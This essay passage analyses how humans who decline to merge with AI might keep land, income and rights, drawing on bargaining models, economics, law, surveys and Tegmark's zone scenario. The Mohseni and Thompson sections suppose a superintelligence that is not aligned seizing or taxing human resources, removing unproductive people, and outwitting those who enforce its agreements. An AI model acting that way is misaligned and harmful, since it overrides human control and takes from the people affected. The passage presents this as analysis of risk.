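In this formula *x* is the share that humans need, and *κ* is the AI's capability, meaning how much it achieves towards its own goal with all the resources. If humans need 0.1 and capability is 1, the AI's alignment must be at least 0.1 ÷ 0.73, or 0.14. If capability is 100, alignment must be at least 10 ÷ 10.63, or 0.94. Humans gain the same amount from their share in both cases, but the more capable AI gives up a hundred times as much progress towards its own goal by providing it.

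| AI's capability | Least alignment needed under any method of bargaining | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.9994 | 0.9996 |

The exact numbers depend on the units used for human welfare and the AI's goal, so the important result is that the requirement approaches 1. This result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from one more unit of resources grows without limit compared with the value humans would get from that unit. An AI that wanted to make as many computers as possible would probably fit the premise. One that wanted to run a single city well would not, because it would eventually have enough resources.

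Mohseni tested the model with 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In some of them, the AI was very independent, bargained strongly and could leave humans much worse off if talks failed. Among these, the median alignment required was 0.98 when the AI's goals were insatiable and 0.51 when the value of its goals didn't grow with capability. An AI with modest goals might therefore need to care only moderately about people.

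Human needs could also shrink. If human productivity rose a hundredfold along with the AI's capability, even an AI with all the bargaining power would need an alignment of only 0.21. But people need some land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. Mohseni also accepts that an AI could leave humans with what they owned if it wanted none of it.

Hanson answered that people should rely on law instead of shared values. Mohseni replies that laws need someone to enforce them. If humans still have leverage, they can punish an AI that breaks the law. If they have none, enforcement must come from another AI that cares about humans or from a constraint built into the AI, which is a form of alignment. Even if robots depended on property law, as Hanson hopes, they could agree on a law that protected only one another's property, as people have often done to exclude other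 groups.

A reservation could be more secure if people set it up early. A side that is growing stronger can't easily promise to keep today's terms, because it may later be able to break them without being punished. Mohseni therefore recommends creating ways to bind AI to future terms while people can still stop its development. That would be the best time to set aside land and energy, though the arrangement would have to hold against an AI that might eventually outwit its enforcers.

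### Why a selfish superintelligence might hold back

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) argues that even an AI that cared nothing for people might not take everything they had. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc, which humans produce, and then considers cases in which the humans' position is weaker and weaker.

If people are able and willing to punish theft, the AI buys its zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI therefore takes only some of the zinc, so that people stay.

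Even if people have nowhere else to go, the AI has an interest in keeping them productive. Suppose it can either seize 100 units of zinc this year, after which discouraged humans will produce only 10 a year for it to take, or tax them 40 units every year. After three years both plans have yielded a total of 120 units, and after that taxing yields more. The AI will choose taxes as long as it values each year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as the previous year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can live indefinitely, and warns that trying to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals could encourage it to plunder.

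In the worst case, the AI has only one chance to deal with the humans. The humans can then produce just enough zinc for themselves, which leaves little worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson concludes that humans lose everything only if they can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and the AI is impatient.

This is a good reply to the idea that power and selfishness are enough to produce a catastrophe. But most of Thompson's cases require humans to produce something the AI wants. Like Smith, he suggests they would, because a superintelligence would have better uses for its time than making zinc. Competition between AIs wouldn't help humans much if they produced nothing the AIs wanted. Mohseni calculates that rival AIs would bid for human cooperation only up to what it was worth to them, which is 5% of output if their independence is 0.95.

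An AI's patience could also harm people who no longer produced much. Suppose the AI could collect 40 units a year from them in taxes, or remove them and earn 60 a year by using their land itself. The longer it expected to live, the more it would gain by removing them. The humans could not deter it by refusing to produce, because it could still take the land.

Thompson also sets a lower standard than Mohseni does. A taxed population survives, and its ruler may pay for its healthcare and education, but Thompson admits that such a ruler could equally be a rational slave-owner. People could avoid destruction and still live much worse than they did before AI. Thompson adds that humans could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the harm it caused, such as pollution, but only if they had something it wanted.

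### Where merged humans belong

Neither Mohseni nor Thompson discusses merged humans. Mohseni comes closest, by considering AI that remains a tool. In that case, the other side in the bargain is whoever controls the AI, and alignment means how much those people care about everyone else. Merged humans fit this description well. They would start out on the AI's side, competing with unmerged humans for land and energy.

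Merged humans would probably be kinder rivals than an indifferent AI, at least while they still had unmerged friends and relatives. Their wants might also be easier to satisfy, because a person who mostly wants a long life, good company and interesting work can have enough. If so, the premise that goals are insatiable would be false for them, and ordinary human concern for others might be enough to protect people who had not merged. But those who want to be richer or safer than their neighbours would keep wanting more, because their neighbours would keep growing too.

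Generosity would also be hard to sustain. Suppose some merged people leave 10% of their resources to the unmerged and others leave nothing. If growth depends on what each keeps, the selfish ones will take over unless they expect to lose at least 10% in penalties. By Mohseni's formula, catching half of them and confiscating a fifth of the resources of those caught would be just enough. Even merged people who cared about the unmerged would be tempted to let others give. A tax would deal with both problems, but merged people would have to agree to it.

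Merged humans could be useful allies against a separate AI, because they would understand it better than unmerged people could and might control the chips and power stations it needed. But whatever they won would belong to them. In Mohseni's example, 5% of humanity controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92, even if the AI is not aligned at all. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI's alignment must be 0.81 when its independence is only 0.5, because Mohseni assumes that they bargain from a weaker position and have more to lose. If merged humans were the elite, they could make a separate deal that left out the unmerged.

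Unmerged people would be safer if merged humans needed them. Merged humans might need them for a while, for instance as voters, customers or the parents of people who would later merge. But merged people with living bodies could have their own children, and uploads could copy themselves, so an alliance based on need would probably weaken, as the AI's dependence on humans would.

Shared property law could last longer. Someone who merges at 40 may already own a house, shares and a pension under the same laws as their unmerged neighbours. If the merged majority voted to cancel old deeds, they would put their own at risk. A separate AI would have no such property to lose. Hanson's argument for law is therefore more convincing for merged humans than for separate AI, at least while much of their wealth dates from before they merged.

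A special reservation for unmerged people would lack this protection, because merged people could abolish it without endangering their own property. It would also need a rule for owners who later decided to merge. If they could keep their reserved land, merged people could own much of it within a few generations without any sales. If they had to give it up, poor families could still merge only by surrendering their most valuable possession, while rich families could live on their other wealth.

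## Laws and political choices that would keep humans separate

A reservation of land or energy would last only as long as governments upheld it, and merged people would help choose those governments. Laws could keep humans separate by protecting people who refuse to merge, by limiting merging for everyone, or by stopping anyone from building the superintelligence that makes merging attractive. Someone could support one of these and oppose the others. A libertarian, for example, might defend the right to refuse an implant but oppose limits on getting one.

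### The right to refuse

In most countries, doctors may not operate on a competent adult without consent, so people can already refuse an implant. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has tried to extend this protection. In November 2025 its 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which covers devices that interact with the nervous system. It rejects both open coercion and implicit pressure to use them. It also says that workers should have to opt in and be free to opt out at any time, and that healthy children should not use the technology to improve their performance. But the Recommendation isn't legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* points out, so a government that ignored it would face no penalty beyond criticism.

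Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that one of its headsets had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws could help merged people keep their thoughts private. They do much less for someone who doesn't want a device, because no company would have that person's neural data to misuse.

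Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) notes that some American states have banned employers from requiring workers to get implants. Wisconsin passed its ban in 2006, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for each day of violation.

An employer could obey a law protecting the right to refuse an implant and still get rid of everyone who refused. Suppose an accounting firm never mentions implants but expects each employee to complete 40 audits a month. Merged accountants manage this easily, while a woman without an implant completes four. The firm can then dismiss her for low output without violating her right to refuse.

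A stronger law could require employers to accommodate her. American employers already have to accommodate workers' religious practices, but in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023) the Supreme Court held that they may decline if doing so would place a substantial burden on their business. If the woman earns $60,000 and a merged accountant does ten times as much work for the same pay, her work is worth $6,000 to the firm, and keeping her costs it $54,000 a year. A court would probably call that substantial. The government could pay the difference, but for 10 million workers like her that would cost $540 billion a year. It would be simpler to give an income to people who refuse to merge and let them choose their own work.

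People without implants would need banks, courts and hospitals that could still serve them. Governments could require this, much as some places require shops to accept cash. But the fewer people refused implants, the more it would cost to serve each of them, and the harder it would be to persuade everyone else to pay.

### How many people would refuse

Surveys suggest that people who refuse would start out as a large majority.

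| Survey | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US, 2016 | Would you want an implanted chip for a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information"? | 32% | 66% |
| Pew Research Center, US, published 2022 | Would you want a chip implant that let you process information better, if it were available? | 20% | 78% |
| YouGov's *Computer chip technology*, 17 markets, 2024 | Would you consider having a chip implanted in your brain? | 20% | 76% in the US, 79% in Britain |

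The questions are paraphrased except for the words in quotation marks. Pew changed its wording between the two surveys, so the drop from 32% to 20% may not reflect a change in opinion. None of the questions offered superintelligence, a longer life or a way to keep a job, which are the main reasons people might merge.

Other answers suggest that the majority could shrink. In the survey published in 2022, 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get an implant if implants became widespread. Implants would be more acceptable to 59% if people could switch the effects on and off, and to 53% if no surgery were required. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026) reports that 39% of 500 Americans surveyed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were interested in non-surgical brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood. Using such a device is far less than merging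 with AI, but some people might begin that way.

If 78% of voters refused to merge at first and 5% of the remaining refusers changed their minds each year, the refusers would lose their majority in the ninth year. They would therefore have the most power over the rules early on, when merging still seemed like a distant problem.

### Limits on merging

Bublitz and colleagues have proposed a moratorium on non-medical brain implants. Such a moratorium would fit public opinion fairly well. In the 2022 Pew report, 77% of Americans favoured implants that help paralysed people move, but only 25% favoured implants for searching the internet by thought, and 42% opposed them.

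Regulators would find it hard to separate treatment from enhancement. The same implant could help a paralysed man speak and, after a software update, let him search the internet without typing. Regulators would have to control the software as well as the surgery, and decide whether to take away an ability that a patient had come to depend on.

Limits on enhancement can work for a while. After the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and clinics elsewhere did not rush to copy him. But few parents had much to gain from what he offered. An implant that multiplied its owner's earnings would be far more tempting, and a country that allowed it could attract ambitious people from countries that didn't.

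A ban on surgery wouldn't stop people from merging with AI through a screen. To prevent that, a government would have to limit how much people relied on AI, which it could hardly do without monitoring how they think and work. Limiting how capable the AI could be would be less intrusive.

### The moral case for and against merging

People also disagree about whether governments should try to limit merging. In the 2022 Pew report, 63% of Americans thought brain chips for enhancement meddled with nature and crossed a line, while 35% saw them as no different from other ways people try to better themselves. Among highly religious people, 81% thought the chips crossed a line.

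In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV discusses transhumanism and posthumanism as narratives that underlie AI. He contrasts them with an "authentic" way of becoming more than human, through grace, which Christians understand as God's freely given help. Someone who accepts this could see merging as an attempt to get from a machine what only God can give. The pope does not oppose technology in general. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* explains that he wants to "disarm" AI, which means to stop it from dominating people and free it from monopolies.

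Other critics make secular arguments. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that people have equal rights because they share a human essence beneath their differences. He feared that people who changed that essence might stop recognising everyone else as equals. The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes the radical kind. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong* (2013), he argued that radically enhanced beings might matter more morally than ordinary people. It could then be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people to benefit the enhanced, much as scientists now sacrifice mice to develop medicines. He therefore thinks it would be wrong to create such beings.

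Transhumanists reply that people own their bodies and minds. In 2001, Anders Sandberg defended a right to "morphological freedom", meaning the freedom to change one's own body or leave it alone. The principle also protects people who refuse to merge, which makes it attractive to them. Nick Bostrom replied to Fukuyama in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that humans and posthumans could both have dignity, and that modern societies already give equal rights to people with very different abilities. On the worry about moral status, Allen Buchanan argued that anyone who can reason and be accountable to others already has full moral status, so greater intelligence wouldn't add any.

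Bostrom and Buchanan show that merged people could consistently treat everyone else as equals, but they don't show that this would happen. Fukuyama's fear that it wouldn't is reasonable even if there is no human essence, because people have often denied rights to groups they considered inferior.

The case for morphological freedom is strongest when a choice affects only the person who makes it. One person's implant does little harm to others, but if millions of merged people bid up the price of land and drive down wages, people who haven't merged may no longer be able to afford to stay as they are. In that case, a supporter of morphological freedom could accept a tax on merged people to keep refusal affordable. This seems a better justification for regulating merging than the claim that it is unnatural, since it doesn't require agreement about human nature.

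### Who would count as a person

Governments could also keep humans separate by deciding who can own property, sign contracts and vote. Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, and Utah did in 2024. Under such laws, an AI can't own a farm in its own name.

A law that barred AIs from owning land would not stop an AI from running a company that owned land. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American business law might allow an AI to control a company with no human members. A law meant to keep land under human control would therefore have to apply to whoever makes the owner's decisions, as well as to the owner named on the deed.

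The legal position of uploads is unsettled. Under the usual American definition, a person is dead once circulation and breathing, or all functions of the brain, have stopped irreversibly. A woman whose brain was destroyed by the scan would be legally dead, and her house would go to her heirs. Her upload would start out with no property or citizenship. If a court classed the upload as AI, Idaho's law would deny it personhood however human it was.

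Applying laws against AI personhood to uploads would stop them from outvoting biological humans by copying themselves. But if uploads are conscious, it would also turn people into property, and they would have good reason to oppose that legal system. People with implants would still be humans in law, so these laws would not stop them from buying land or holding office, and might encourage people who wanted to merge to keep their bodies.

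### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and keep control. More than 71,000 people have signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, they include five Nobel laureates and major political figures from the left and right.

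Such a ban would remove the main reason to merge, since nobody would have to keep up with a superintelligence. But the ban could be temporary. If scientists and the public were satisfied, companies could build a superintelligence, and people would again have to decide whether to merge, though with an AI they had better reason to trust.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, adds that the United States would seek international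 agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

The bill's definitions are very broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors have said today's models can do. Their summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. An upload of an ordinary person would match those abilities, so the law would ban such uploads if it treated them as AI.

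A ban that defined superintelligence more narrowly would leave more room for useful AI, but it would also make it easier for a company to stop just short of the limit and then cross it in secret. A ban could last for decades, but only if cheating were extremely rare. Suppose ten countries could build superintelligence, and each had an independent 2% chance every year of doing so despite a ban. The chance that none did so in 30 years would be only about 0.2%. If inspections cut each country's annual risk to 0.1%, that chance would rise to about 74%.

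Enforcement that strict has its own dangers. *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes a future in which a surveillance state permanently blocks superintelligence by banning some AI research. In another future, people build a single superintelligence to prevent anyone from creating a second. Humans joined to machines exist in that future, but technology never advances much further. This second approach would avoid the surveillance state, but people would have to solve the alignment problem before they could trust the superintelligence.

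Americans seem to want caution, though not necessarily a halt to all AI. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports polling by the statement's organisers, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These results are compatible, because someone can want better chatbots but not superintelligence. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

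### Keeping humans in charge

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever willingly hand authority to superintelligent AI. According to Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), some people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman against a loss of "agency and control".

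Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

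All of them said publicly that they wanted humans to stay in charge. Castro points out that it is getting harder to distinguish AI that governs people from AI that takes on more of their work and decisions. A minister who approves every policy an AI drafts still legally governs, though the AI may have made most of the choices.

Merging would make it even harder to keep humans in charge. If a law required a human to make the final decision, a merged human would qualify even if the AI part did nearly all the thinking. To keep unmerged people in charge, a country would have to reserve certain offices for them. It could scan candidates for implants, but it would struggle to detect a candidate who did whatever a chatbot advised.

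### Separate zones under one property law

Even if nobody stops superintelligence, unmerged people might live apart from it. Tegmark imagines an Earth with three kinds of zones. Superintelligent AIs own most of the machine zones, which they fill with factories and computers. In the mixed zones, humans live among robots, uploaded minds and people who have merged with machines. The human-only zones ban enhanced people and any machine with human-level intelligence or above. Life there is much as it is today, but with little poverty and cures for most diseases.

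This world depends on one rule, respect for private property, which protects humans as well as AIs. The human-only zones began when groups of landowners agreed never to sell to non-humans. In the mixed zones, land is the only thing humans own that machines want to buy, and most landowners have sold a little of it for a permanent basic income.

Tegmark doubts that this would last. He sees no obvious reason for AIs to respect the property of people they don't need, and he rejects Ray Kurzweil's suggestion that they would do so out of gratitude. He points out that humans use birth control even though DNA made them. Even law-abiding AIs could persuade people to campaign to allow land sales, and an opponent of technology might sell a field to save a sick child. The ban on selling to non-humans also wouldn't keep out buyers who had merged with AI if the law still classed them as human.

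*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more hopeful about existing institutions. It points out that Karl Marx saw real dangers in industrialisation, such as falling wages and concentrated power, but wrongly concluded that only a radical change of system could avert them. Property rights, free contracts and democracy helped produce a much better result. However, factory owners in Marx's time needed workers, who could strike, and governments needed soldiers and taxpayers, while a superintelligent economy might need none of them.

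Low birth rates could also empty the human-only zones, even if no one sold land. If women in a zone of one million people had 1.4 children each, every generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before. After 17 generations, or roughly 500 years, about 1,000 people would remain.

### What the Amish have and a human zone would lack

Tegmark compares people in the human-only zones to the Amish, a Christian group that limits its use of modern technology. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, nearly all in the United States. Their numbers double roughly every 20 years because they have large families and most of their children choose to join the church as adults. They have thrived even though other Americans outnumber them by more than 800 to one.

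The Amish have no reserved territory. They buy farms on the open market and own them under the same law as everyone else. As farmland has become more expensive, many have started new settlements in cheaper areas or taken up trades such as carpentry and building. They can afford land because they sell furniture, food and labour to outsiders. People in Tegmark's human-only zones would have nothing to sell that the machines need, so they could never buy more land as their population grew. If they multiplied as fast as the Amish, the same land would hold 32 times as many people after a century.

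American law also makes exceptions for the Amish. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed them to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, usually at about 14. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security taxes in 1965 because their communities look after their own members. In 1982 the Court ruled that an Amish employer still had to pay those taxes for his workers, but Congress exempted such cases in 1988.

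People who refused to merge for non-religious reasons might be treated less favourably. The Court stressed in *Yoder* that the Amish way of life was religious and about three centuries old, and that someone who rejected modern values on philosophical grounds, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would not have the same claim. Catholics who followed the pope's teaching might therefore have a stronger case than atheists who preferred to stay human.

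Children raise a further problem because they may not want the separate life their parents chose. Justice William Douglas objected in *Yoder* that the Court should have asked the children what they wanted. An Amish teenager who leaves can still catch up at school, but a child in a human-only zone might be too old for an implant to work well by the time they could choose, and might then never catch up with people who had merged young. The zone would need to let children leave while an implant would still work well, but it would shrink if too many left.

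The Amish also depend on other people's soldiers, police and courts to protect their farms, since they refuse military service. This works because the United States is fairly stable and most Americans don't mind having them as neighbours. People in a human-only zone would similarly need merged people or AIs to protect them, and could do even less than the Amish to enforce that protection.

Native Americans fared much worse. In 1887 their nations held about 138 million acres of land, much of it under treaties. That year Congress passed the Dawes Act, which allowed the government to divide shared land into individual plots and sell the "surplus" to settlers. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override its treaties with them. By 1934 they had about 48 million acres left. Amish farmers have the same kind of deeds as their neighbours, but a human-only zone with its own rules would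 be more like the treaty land, and easier for a majority to take.
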